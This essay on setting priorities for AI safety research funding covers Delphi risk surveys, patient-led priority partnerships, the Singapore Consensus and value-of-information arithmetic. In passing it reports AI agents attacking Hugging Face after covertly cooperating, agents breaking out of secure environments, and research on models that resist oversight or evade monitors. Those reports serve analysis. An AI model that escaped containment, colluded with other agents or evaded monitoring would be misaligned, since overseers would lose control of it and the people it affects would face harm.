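Which column a funder uses matters more. The levels of financial loss rise about a hundredfold at each step, from "substantial" (up to $100 million) to "severe" (up to $10 billion) to "catastrophic" ($100 billion and far beyond). Suppose one risk is certain to cause a severe loss of $1 billion, and another has an even chance of causing a substantial loss of $10 million or a catastrophic loss of $1 trillion. Both have a severity score of 4, but the expected loss from the second is about 500 times as large.

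The real results show a smaller mismatch between severity rankings and the chance of catastrophe. Experts gave misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human goals, about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual, well above the figure for false information. Yet false information ranked among the top five risks by severity, while misaligned AI did not. A foundation that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should rank risks by their chance of catastrophe.

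Everyone on the panel also chose the three risks that worried them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and AI-driven disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). These choices are a useful check on the severity ratings, which came only from specialists. Weapons and power rank high on both measures. Overreliance on AI came eighth as a concern but only 20th on severity, which may mean that outsiders overrate it or that the severity scale fails to measure something about it.

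Saeri and colleagues published the data from their Delphi study, but the paper gives no figures on how answers changed between rounds. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether discussion brought the experts closer to agreement or changed their answers at all. Small changes would be hard to interpret anyway. From the second round on, the form came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds, so an average could have shifted because people left.

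### Beliefs and frequencies

Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody can yet check them against events. The intervals show roughly how much the average would vary if the team recruited another panel in the same way, but a second panel could share all the errors of the first, so the intervals don't show whether the average is accurate. The averages also hide disagreement, which the paper found was greatest about the worst outcomes.

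Summaries tend to omit the warning. MIT Sloan published an article about the study with the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds", which presents an opinion about risk as a measurement. The paper is partly responsible for this reading because it compares its figures with the limits that risk regulators use for hazards such as dam failures.

Outside comparisons offer only weak support. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That would allow a true figure of 3% where the panel said 21%. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for catastrophes that kill 800 million people, so they don't contradict the panel.

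The study also doesn't show how much its probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI, a question Vasco Grilo raised in a comment on the forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). If experts would give nearly the same answer for cyberattacks of every kind, then AI may be adding less risk than the figure suggests. The objection matters to research funders, who want to know how much harm there would be without AI's contribution.

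### What a ranking of risks adds to a ranking of research

The Delphi study covers topics that O'Brien and colleagues left out, including inequality, governance failure and the AI race. It also has far more raters per item, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the opacity of AI systems, compared with as few as three in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. But its panel did not judge research projects, their cost or their chance of success.

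The fall between the two scenarios is not a clear measure of tractability. The chance of catastrophe from the AI race drops by about ten percentage points with pragmatic mitigations, and that from power centralisation by about seven. MIT's page on the study presents a set of experts' comments on the worst risks as views on their tractability, but Saeri and colleagues give three possible explanations for the differences: mitigations may work better against some risks, people may already be putting some of them in place, or high estimates may leave more room for a drop. They say their design can't separate these explanations. They also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and those policies might not depend on new research.

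The categories of the two exercises meet in a few places.

| Risk in the Delphi study | Nearest areas in the survey |
| --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons evaluations (2nd), cyberattack evaluations (5th) |
| Dangerous capabilities | Emergence (1st), evaluations of deception (3rd), hidden capabilities (6th) |
| Centralisation of power | Methods for reducing power concentration (dropped, too few ratings) |
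| False information | Grounding models in verified sources during training (66th) |
| Competitive dynamics | None |

The two panels agree about weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels would be, because both drew on people who publish about AI risk and read much of the same work. The Delphi experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, so the value of another evaluation depends largely on whether those governments and developers would act on it.

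The Delphi panel put power centralisation near the top on every measure, but the survey doesn't cover it, so a funder who relied on the survey alone would overlook it. The panel's ranking doesn't mean that technical research could do much about the problem. One Delphi participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" and doubted that technical interventions could reverse it.

The Delphi panel ranked false information fifth among risks on severity, but the survey's five raters gave the nearest research area an importance of only 2.60. Both could be right, because false information could be a large problem that better-sourced training does little to solve. The survey's harm threshold may also have lowered the score, since people can rarely trace a hundred deaths to false beliefs.

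The two exercises also set different thresholds for financial losses, which affects comparisons between them. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to count $10 billion in losses as a catastrophe, but raised the figure to $100 billion after a trial run, partly because estimates of existing cybercrime damage already exceeded $10 billion a year. O'Brien and colleagues used $10 billion for severe harm. A survey respondent could therefore rate a cybersecurity area as important for reducing losses of a size cybercrime already causes, while a Delphi expert who gave cyberattacks a high chance of catastrophe was considering much larger harm.

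A foundation could use the Delphi results to decide which harms to cover, then look for research options on each, using the survey as one source among several. It shouldn't multiply the Delphi's probabilities by the survey's promise scores. The importance rating already reflects how much harm is at stake, so the product would count that harm twice.

### What 2026 has overtaken

O'Brien and colleagues finished collecting answers in March 2025 and noted even then that new "reasoning" models had raised problems their list didn't cover. The Delphi panel gave its last answers in November 2025. Some of what the experts considered possible in the future has since happened.

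In the Delphi comments, one expert predicted that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own. By November 2026, estimates of recent models' time horizon had already reached about one human work week, the lower end of that range. Another panellist doubted that AI tools could yet form their own goals. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Bengio described a misaligned goal as one of the causes. People can dispute that interpretation, but the panellist's remark alone no longer justifies giving misalignment a low probability.

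The survey's treatment of AI that does AI research looks even more dated. It left evaluations of this ability out of its ranking because too few people rated them. In October 2026, METR attributed most of a marked speed-up in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of its own AI in research. Whether or not METR's estimate is right, an up-to-date ranking would have to include this area, which would require enough people to rate it.

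The July attack supports some of the survey's ratings. The survey's experts gave high importance to monitoring agents and to how groups of agents behave, and the agents in the attack had cooperated covertly beforehand. The Delphi panel placed multi-agent risks in neither its top five for severity nor its top five concerns. One incident doesn't prove the survey's experts right, but the Delphi panel would probably rate multi-agent risks higher in a new round.

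Neither of the Delphi study's scenarios describes the world very well any more. The business-as-usual scenario assumed no additional safeguards, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and OpenAI abandoned a planned release on safety grounds. These steps still fall short of the coordinated programme of mitigation assumed in the other scenario. Actual conditions lie somewhere between the two, and the study gives no way to interpolate between their percentages.

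The year's effect on the tractability ratings is harder to judge. Experts rated isolating the environments in which models run at 3.43 before agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of supposedly secure ones. Researchers now have real failures to study, which should make an extra $10 million more productive. But the developers also have a strong reason to spend far more than that themselves, in which case a foundation's grant might add very little.

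## Setting priorities as a coalition

A grant for containing AI agents adds little if a developer or another funder is about to pay for the same work. The foundation can't learn about such plans from expert ratings, but it might by setting its priorities together with developers, governments and other funders.

Partners can also share costs. A secure facility where outside auditors test unreleased models might cost more than the foundation's whole $10 million, but four funders could build it together. A joint list may also carry more authority, because people have little reason to act on a list they had no say in.

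A coalition's priorities also depend on who takes part. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in registered trials with those in the research priorities of British patients and clinicians. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments in those priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

Organisers also hope that helping to choose a question will make partners more committed to funding the research or using the answer. There is little evidence on whether it does. Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people familiar with 25 health partnerships, partly because few studies had looked at how such partnerships plan for what happens after they publish their priorities.

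### How the need for agreement shapes the list

Suppose a developer, a government agency and a consumer group rate two options from 0 to 10. All three give tests of containment a 6. A study of developers' unpublished incident records gets 10 from the agency, 10 from the consumer group and 1 from the developer, which would have to hand over the records. The study has the higher average, 7 against 6, but if every partner has a veto and the developer uses its own, only the containment tests make the list. The veto is informative, because nobody can do the study without the developer's records. But a reader who sees only the final list won't know that two of the three partners preferred the study.

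Partners can also avoid a dispute by accepting one another's favourites, which makes the list longer, or by wording priorities more broadly. For example, an interpretability researcher and a security engineer might disagree about which monitor to build but both accept "better monitoring of agents" as a priority, which leaves the funder to settle the disagreement alone.

### The James Lind Alliance

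The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose the ten most important unanswered questions about a health topic. It aims to make funders aware of what matters to the people who need to use the research, according to the Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*. *Ethics and health research priority setting* explains that the Alliance deliberately excludes drug companies and other businesses, and researchers who are not also patients, carers or clinicians.

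De Silva, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters Most*, followed the alliance's procedure for childhood and adolescent cancer in Australia:

1. **Steering group.** In March 2024 the team set up the partnership. Its steering group had 24 members, including seven parents and two adult survivors, and an independent facilitator from the UK chaired the meetings.
2. **First survey.** For three months, patients, survivors, caregivers and health professionals could each submit up to five questions. The 229 respondents sent in 602 questions within the scope. A researcher also interviewed young patients and their siblings at a hospital, and the children could write or draw their answers.
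3. **Merging.** The team combined the submissions into 49 summary questions. Members of the steering group held 18 online meetings about the grouping and wording.
4. **Evidence check.** Between January and March 2025, the team searched for research reviews and large national studies from the previous ten years. It kept questions that existing research had answered only in part or not at all.
5. **Interim ranking.** In a second survey, 474 people each chose up to ten questions. The team ranked the results separately for patients and survivors, caregivers, and professionals, and gave the three groups equal weight. The top 19 questions went forward.
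6. **Workshop.** In June 2025, 27 people met online for a day. Small mixed groups ranked the 19 questions, and the facilitators averaged the rankings. The participants then moved to new groups and ranked the questions again, and the average of those rankings produced the top ten.

The work took about 15 months from the start of the partnership to the workshop, and the paper appeared almost a year after that.

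The fifth step gave the groups equal weight. Only 32 patients and survivors answered the second survey, against 289 caregivers, so one patient's choice counted roughly nine times as much as one caregiver's. Without this rule, the caregivers would have dominated the ranking. De Silva and colleagues report that the top-ranked questions stayed much the same across subgroups, so the rule may not have changed the top of the list much.

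Other partnerships protect each group more directly. *Setting research priorities for management and treatment of hyperhidrosis* describes a partnership on excessive sweating whose organisers ranked the questions separately for clinicians and for patients with their families and friends. They then took each group's top ten to the workshop, which came to 23 questions rather than at most 20, presumably because of ties. A question can therefore reach the workshop even if the other group hardly cares about it, but its supporters still have to persuade a mixed group there.

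A top ten forces people to leave things out, but only within one topic. Crocker, Moore and colleagues count over 150 partnerships that have published priorities in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, which makes about 1,500 priorities, some of them similar. None of the partnerships had to compare priorities across topics, such as sweating and cancer. The result can also depend on how the organisers run the process. In *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) warn that uncertainties about the process may influence the top ten, and want teams to report them.

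The alliance's rule on who takes part would exclude most of the people who have set AI safety priorities so far, because the experts in both large exercises on AI were mainly researchers. A James Lind partnership on AI agents would instead ask people who have to live with the results, such as security staff at companies that use agents, government testers and victims of AI-assisted fraud. They probably know better than a researcher which findings they could use. The method is less suited to catastrophes that have not happened, because nobody has the kind of first-hand experience that makes a patient's view of cancer research valuable.

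### Sutherland's hundred questions

The conservation biologist William Sutherland developed another procedure, which produces longer lists and relies more on discussion among specialists. For *One Hundred Questions of Importance to the Conservation of Global Biological Diversity* (2009), he and his colleagues went through these steps:

1. Representatives of 21 international organisations, regional and working groups of a scientific society, and 12 academics collected questions through workshops, emails and conversations. They gathered 2,291 questions from 761 people.
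2. The participants voted by email to shorten the list.
3. At a two-day workshop they discussed, merged, reworded and cut the remaining questions until they had 100.

Most of the final questions took shape during the workshop and were not simply the most popular submissions. In a 2011 paper on the method, Sutherland and colleagues give rules for a good question. A research team should be able to answer it with a realistic study, and the answer should be factual and not depend on values. The question should be more specific than a general topic and need more than "yes", "no" or "it all depends" as an answer. For example, "How much does a monitor's detection rate fall when an agent reasons in Swahili?" would meet these rules, but "How can we make agents safe?" would not.

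Even with such rules, a coalition tends to prefer broad questions. Sutherland's first exercise, published in 2006, reduced 1,003 questions about British ecology to 100. Academics took part, but the organisers shortened the list according to the policy organisations' preferences. The team was most struck that those organisations preferred general questions to narrow ones. Policy deals with broad issues, but scientists are usually better equipped to answer specific questions, so someone still had to work out researchable questions from the general ones.

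Almost ten years after the global exercise, Tommaso Jucker and colleagues (2018) asked conservationists how relevant each of the 100 questions still was, and counted the review articles on each. Several questions that people considered highly relevant had few reviews, including questions about freshwater ecosystems and about the effects of conservation measures. The number of reviews is a rough measure of effort, but it suggests that some of the published priorities attracted little work.

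A list of 100 questions suits a research community, whose members can each take a few. A foundation with three grants to award would have to rank the questions itself, so it might prefer the alliance's top ten.

### Coalitions in an emergency

After the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, WHO created the R&D Blueprint, a plan for speeding up research on diseases that could cause the next emergency. Experts drew up its first list of priority diseases at a two-day meeting in December 2015. For the 2018 revision, WHO used a Delphi survey to narrow the candidates, had experts score them on criteria such as severity and spread between people, and convened another two-day meeting to settle the list. The eight entries were unranked and included "Disease X", which stood for a possible serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill.

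WHO's Blueprint excluded diseases that already had major research and control programmes. This rule left out malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and influenza, even though they kill far more people than most of the listed diseases. An AI coalition could use a similar rule to exclude problems that developers already have strong commercial reasons to solve.

Some funding did follow the original 2015 list. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a vaccine fund launched in 2017, chose Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS as its first targets, all of which were on it. MERS shared its entry with SARS, another coronavirus disease. Neither had a licensed vaccine when COVID-19 appeared, but Oxford's scientists had already tried the technology behind their COVID-19 vaccine in one for MERS. The list may have helped even though work on its most relevant entry was unfinished.

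WHO produced the COVID-19 research roadmap much faster. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, brought several hundred experts and funders together on 11 and 12 February, and published the roadmap in March. To save time, WHO skipped the open survey of patients and clinicians and the evidence check that the James Lind Alliance uses. The roadmap covered nine areas, from the origin of the virus to social science, and identified eight immediate actions. One was to test treatments with "master protocols", shared trial designs that let many hospitals compare several treatments at once.

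Some trials worked this way, including WHO's own Solidarity trial and Britain's RECOVERY, which enrolled its first patients in March 2020. By June, RECOVERY had shown that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients, and that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among those on ventilators by about a third.

Most trials were much less useful. In July 2020 the news site STAT analysed about 1,200 registered COVID-19 trials and found that one in six was testing hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. Almost 40% planned to enrol fewer than 100 patients. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration later found that only about 5% of the treatment groups in registered trials were in randomised studies large enough to produce reliable results.

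The small trials achieved so little because they had too few patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25% to 20%, a trial needs about 1,100 patients in each of two groups. With 50 in each, the expected number of deaths is 12 or 13 in one group and 10 in the other, and chance alone often produces a larger gap. Twenty-two such trials would use as many patients as one that could settle the question, and if they differed in doses and in the outcomes they measured, their results would be hard to combine. Safety teams that each test a monitor on their own small, private set of agent transcripts have a similar problem.

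The experts at the February meeting had largely agreed on what to study. But WHO could not stop a hospital from starting its own small trial, and the roadmap did not assign patients or money to the questions. A few months later, Alice Norton and colleagues asked researchers around the world about the roadmap. Most of it still seemed relevant, but interest had moved from vaccines and drugs towards the effects of public health measures, and new priorities had emerged, especially in poorer countries.

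Polašek, Wazny and colleagues (2022) used the CHNRI method in *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* to set priorities for those countries. They wrote the protocol in September 2021 and finished within six months. They invited 642 members of the International Society of Global Health, of whom 79 proposed questions, and then reduced the questions to a list of 192. The list was scored by 52 people, 27 of them based in low- or middle-income countries. They left out the usual option of weighting the criteria. Because the society finds its members through their academic publications, patients and the general public had no part in the scoring.

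The top question, with a score of 0.90 out of 1, was about barriers to fair access to vaccination. At the time, about 15% of people in Africa had received a dose, compared with almost 63% worldwide. The second question was about the most effective strategies for managing COVID-19 "globally and in LMIC" (low- and middle-income countries), which is broad enough to cover much of the field. A much more specific question, about how reopening schools affected illness, tied for the highest score on reducing the burden of disease. It missed the top 15 because it scored lower on equity and on the potential to change how people understood the problem.

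Polašek and colleagues called on funders to act on this list but did not track what they funded, so it is unclear whether funders followed it. Timing was also a problem, because the Omicron variant emerged while the exercise was under way and the paper appeared in April 2022, more than two years after WHO's roadmap. Polašek and colleagues advise readers to consider this timing when interpreting the results. In AI safety, where the leading systems can change completely in six months, even a fast scoring exercise could come out late.

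### The Singapore Consensus

The broadest coalition to set priorities for AI safety research has met twice in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal of the first meeting, in April 2025.

A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Tsinghua University's Lan Xue, wrote a draft beforehand. They combined the first International AI Safety Report with 13 other agendas and frameworks, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds. Song and colleagues say they designed the result to bring together "points of broad consensus".

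One of the 13 sources, the survey of open problems by Anwar and colleagues, also supplied most of the list in O'Brien and colleagues' expert survey. Any overlap in topics between the consensus and the expert survey is therefore partly due to this shared source.

A steering committee of 14 and the participants of a May 2026 meeting revised the first edition to produce the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, reports over 100 contributors from 13 countries. The table lists its four areas.

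| Area | Examples of research | Main change since 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Tests of dangerous capabilities; studies of effects on society; secure access for auditors | More on models that recognise tests; the science of measurement loses its own section |
| Development | Specifying how a system should behave; building it; verifying that it does so | Models with downloadable parameters get their own section |
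| Control | Monitoring systems in use; overseeing systems more capable than their overseers | Tracking AI across society moves to the new fourth area |
| Societal resilience | Incident response; faster repair of software; ways to identify agents | Was a single paragraph under control |

Casper and Mindermann attribute the new area to the growth in misuse and malfunctions, which they take as a sign that prevention alone is not enough. A companion report to the second edition covers managing the risks of AI agents. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

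The new edition singles out three priorities as critical after the past year's developments:

- preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks and fake sexual images, and making society more resilient to it
- making open-weight models safer as they approach the abilities of the best closed ones
- finding evaluations, training methods and controls that still work on AI systems that resist oversight

Neither edition's account of its process mentions a vote, a score or a ranking. The writers drafted, collected comments and redrafted. Casper and Mindermann give reasons for each of the three priorities, but they don't say how these three were chosen over others or how many contributors agreed. They acknowledge in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research. The first edition recommends the Delphi method and similar techniques for assessing AI risks, but its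 writers used none of them on their own list.

### Who took part in Singapore

The agreement is impressive more because of who took part than because of how they reached it. The 2025 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined in 2026. Contributors in both years also included staff of the EU's AI Office, civil society groups, and government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

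Neither list names anyone from the US federal government or from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. These absences matter because the list of priorities is meant to encourage cooperation between states and gives open-weight models a high priority. Casper and Mindermann also note that the contributors wrote in English and represented only some parts of the world, and that about 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Everyone took part as an individual, so an employee's name on the list does not commit the company.

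Still, people from rival companies and states accepted one text, which is evidence of common ground. They could do so without agreeing on how large the risks were. The first edition reports that expert opinion on loss of control ranges from "implausible" to "likely", yet its contributors accepted research on that risk as a priority. Someone who considers a danger unlikely can still want better ways to measure it. The narrow scope probably helped too, since both editions leave out policy research, which would have given rival governments more to argue about.

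### What a funder can do with the consensus

A funder who must choose between projects gets much less help. The three proposals from the beginning were on refusals in other languages, detecting deception from a model's internal computations, and how companies could check one another's promises. The 2026 edition covers all three topics. It calls for safety tests across many languages, discusses methods for inferring what a model internally "believes", and recommends hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping their commitments. The foundation could cite the consensus for any of the proposals, so it can't use the consensus to decide which to reject.

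The three critical priorities don't narrow the field much either, since Casper and Mindermann list sections from all four areas for work on them. A separate part of the report lists more priorities under seven policy headings, from child safety to AI agents in the economy.

The organisers could reply that the consensus was never meant for choosing grants. Casper and Mindermann hope it can inform research funding, show where researchers need more transparency from developers, and encourage competitors to share information. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, representatives of the Singaporean agency that helped organise the first meeting describe the consensus as a shared roadmap and a common language for cooperation, and they expect to revise it as technology changes.

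This is a fair defence, and the consensus is more useful for finding partners than for ranking proposals. Both editions mark "areas of mutual interest", where competitors would lose little by working together, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. These areas include reports of serious incidents, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and shared filters that remove instructions for biological weapons from training data. A foundation that wants developers to share the cost of research or adopt its results could start with these areas. But the most valuable research may fall outside them. Song and colleagues note, for instance, that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities from a model could be too sensitive to share.

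The second edition also hints at what research funders could leave to others. On sexual images of children and similar abuse, Casper and Mindermann call the science "comparatively mature" and see the main obstacles as gaps in common standards, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A funder could reasonably conclude that getting platforms to use existing detection methods, or developing safeguards that survive tampering, is worth more than developing another way to detect such images.

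A third edition could go further with little extra work by borrowing the James Lind Alliance's interim ranking. Each participant would choose ten topics from the draft, and the organisers would publish separate totals for companies, governments, universities and civil society. A funder could then see which topics every group wanted, which ones only companies wanted, and which ones almost nobody chose when limited to ten. Some governments or companies might refuse to take part if the results could embarrass them, though anonymous votes would reduce that risk.

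## Calculating what an answer would be worth

A foundation that has partners and an agreed list of questions still doesn't know how much each answer would be worth. Decision analysts call this the *value of information*, the expected gain from making a decision after learning the answer instead of before. To estimate it, they start with the decision that the answer is supposed to inform.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that might be able to break out of its containment. The danger is real with probability 0.2, and if it is real and the developer does nothing, the harm comes to 100 units. A safeguard would prevent all of the harm, but it costs 30 units whether or not the danger is real. Without research, the expected loss is

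- with no safeguard: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- with the safeguard: 30

So the developer's best choice is to release the agent without the safeguard and accept an expected loss of 20.

### Perfect information and real studies

Now imagine a study that shows for certain whether the danger is real. The developer would install the safeguard only if it was, so the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 30 = 6. The study is worth 20 − 6 = 14 units. No study of this question can be worth more, so if the cheapest one costs 15, the foundation can stop there. Analysts call this the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

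EVPI = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E[min_d L(d, θ)]

Here d is the decision, θ ("theta") stands for everything unknown, and L(d, θ) is the loss if the developer chooses d and the truth is θ. E means the probability-weighted average, and min_d means the lowest value across the available decisions. The developer chooses before learning θ in the first term and after learning it in the second.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that the calculated value of an answer can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. That holds only for the decision-maker's own choice, and a published study could still do harm by showing attackers what works.

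Usually several things are unknown, and a study settles only one of them. Suppose the safeguard costs either 10 or 50, with equal probability. A study of the cost alone would lead the developer to buy the safeguard at 10 and do without it at 50, for losses of 10 and 20. The average is 15, so the study is worth 5. The formula for this expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is

EVPPI = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E_φ[min_d E[L(d, θ) | φ]]

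where φ ("phi") is the part of θ that the study would settle. The inner average covers everything that stays unknown once the developer has learned φ, and E_φ averages over what φ might turn out to be. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* treats this figure as a measure of how sensitive a conclusion is to one input.

A funder can't add the values of two separate studies to get the value of doing both. A study of the danger alone is still worth 14, and so is a study of both the danger and the cost, because a developer who knows that the danger is real will buy the safeguard at either price. Adding the 5 that a study of the cost alone is worth would give 19, which is more than complete knowledge is worth.

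Real studies can give wrong answers. Suppose the fixed cost is again 30, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real.

- It gives a warning with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Half of the warnings are correct, so the expected harm after a warning is 50, and the developer installs the safeguard for 30.
- It gives an all-clear with probability 0.68. The danger is then real with probability 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%. The expected harm is about 6, so the developer goes without the safeguard.

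The expected loss is now 0.32 × 30 for the safeguards plus 0.04 × 100 for the dangers that the test missed, or 13.6. The test is therefore worth 20 − 13.6 = 6.4 units. This is its expected value of sample information (EVSI):

EVSI = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E_x[min_d E[L(d, θ) | x]]

where x is the result of the study. To decide whether to fund the test, the foundation subtracts what it costs. A test that costs 2 units has a net benefit of 4.4.

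### Results that would change nothing

Lower the probability of danger to 0.02, so that the expected loss without a safeguard is 2. After a warning from the same test, the danger is real with a probability of about 7.5%, and the expected harm is 7.5. That is still far below 30, so the developer ignores the warning. The test is worth nothing, since neither result would change the choice. (Perfect information would still be worth 1.4, so a much more accurate test might help.)

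A larger risk doesn't necessarily make the test useful. If the probability stays at 0.02 but the harm rises to 10,000 units, the expected harm is 200, ten times as much as in the original example, and the developer installs the safeguard without waiting for a test. Even after an all-clear, the expected harm would be about 51, so the developer would keep the safeguard. The test is again worth nothing by this measure, as is any research that wouldn't change a decision, however large the risk.

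Before funding an AI evaluation, then, the foundation should ask who would act differently after seeing the result, and what score would make them do so. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who work at an evaluation company, give similar advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* They want evaluators to identify the decision before they build the test, and to agree on a threshold while designing the test, before anyone knows the result. Knowing the decision can also reduce what evaluators need to test. In their example, an official is deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help people attack infrastructure. If the official's state has no nuclear plants, the evaluators can leave out nuclear scenarios.

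Sometimes people want to act on a result but can't do so quickly. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) follows one firm's evaluation of its agents. Evaluators reported findings every fortnight, but the firm changed the system in use only three times in five months. The paper takes this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though a firm that bundles its changes into a few releases would show the same pattern. If repairs are the bottleneck, a foundation would do more good by paying engineers to fix known faults than by paying for another round of tests.

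Evaluations also have less direct uses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists basic science, early warning about effects on society, and shared evidence for debates about regulation. Most of these benefits still depend on someone's decision, though it may be one a legislator makes three years from now. The foundation can include such a decision in the calculation if it names the decision and estimates how likely the evaluation is to change it, but a general claim that the evaluation "will inform the debate" is too vague to quantify.

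### Research that produces a method

Much safety research aims to build something, and for that the foundation can multiply four factors:

value = chance of success × chance of adoption × harm avoided × chance that nobody else would have supplied the method

Suppose a team wants to build a safeguard that costs 10 units instead of 30. With a 20% chance of danger, the developer would install it, and the expected loss would fall from 20 to 10. The gain is 10 and not 20, because the developer still has to pay for the safeguard. If the team has a 50% chance of success, the developer has a 60% chance of adopting the result, and there is a 40% chance that someone else would have built the same thing anyway, the project is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 × 0.6 = 1.8 units. (The chance of finishing in time is a further factor.)

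If a developer already has a team working on the cheaper safeguard, the last factor might be only 5%, and the project would be worth 0.15.

The value of a method also depends on what else the foundation funds. If another project lowers the safeguard's cost to 10, the value of the 80% test falls from 6.4 units to 2.8, because the developer loses less by guarding against a danger that isn't there. But each project can also be worthless without the other. If the probability of danger is 0.02 and the new safeguard costs 5, the developer would not install it without a test, and the test is worthless with the old safeguard. Together they reduce the expected loss from 2 to 1.46.

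### Published estimates for AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what share of GDP a society should spend on reducing the chance that AI causes human extinction. In his main case, that chance is 1% over the next ten years if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best share is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how the result changes when he changes one input.

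| Change | Best share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5% |

All of these are large, but Jones also drew five of the inputs at random 10 million times. The average share was 8.1%, and in 33.1% of the draws the best amount was zero. This happens because spending is worthwhile only if

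effectiveness × years × value at stake > 1

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and the value at stake is the expected value of the lives that spending could save, in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so a fivefold cut in effectiveness is enough to make any spending a waste. Jones has no measurements of effectiveness, and the 33.1% depends on the ranges he chose. His model also concerns total spending, so it can't help a funder choose between a monitor and a containment test.

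In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much extinction risk would be acceptable in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. Their main answer is 0.28%, if the risk comes all at once. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research, but again without saying which research to fund.

The Center for AI Safety commissioned models that compare specific programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years". One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on making models robust to attack, and work by other people or on other topics is weighted higher or lower. The estimates per $1 million were about 390 research years for a prize competition, 3,300 for a conference workshop and 29,000 for a social event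 at a conference. The social event cost $5,200, so its estimated benefit was about 150 research years. Before paying for more such events, a funder should check the model's assumption about how many guests changed their research because of the event.

In these models, research also loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. One research year now is therefore worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a current undergraduate would finish a PhD. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a research year now would be worth only 0.23 of one in eight years' time. These values differ by a factor of about 26, which can decide whether student programmes beat programmes for professionals. Research years are also only a proxy, and converting them into harm avoided would take further assumptions.

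*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) shows how easily an input can go wrong. Hazem, a university student, estimated that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to highly effective global health charities. The calculation used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Almost six weeks later, a member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25%. Correcting this input would raise the result about thirtyfold, because the two are roughly proportional. Hazem no longer vouches for the numbers.

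Commenters on the post made the more basic objection that the model left out the possibility that safety research does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* includes this possibility. One commenter quoted its default settings for a small project on misaligned AI as a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, lowering that 70% to 50% reduces the expected benefit to zero.

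### Value of information in health research

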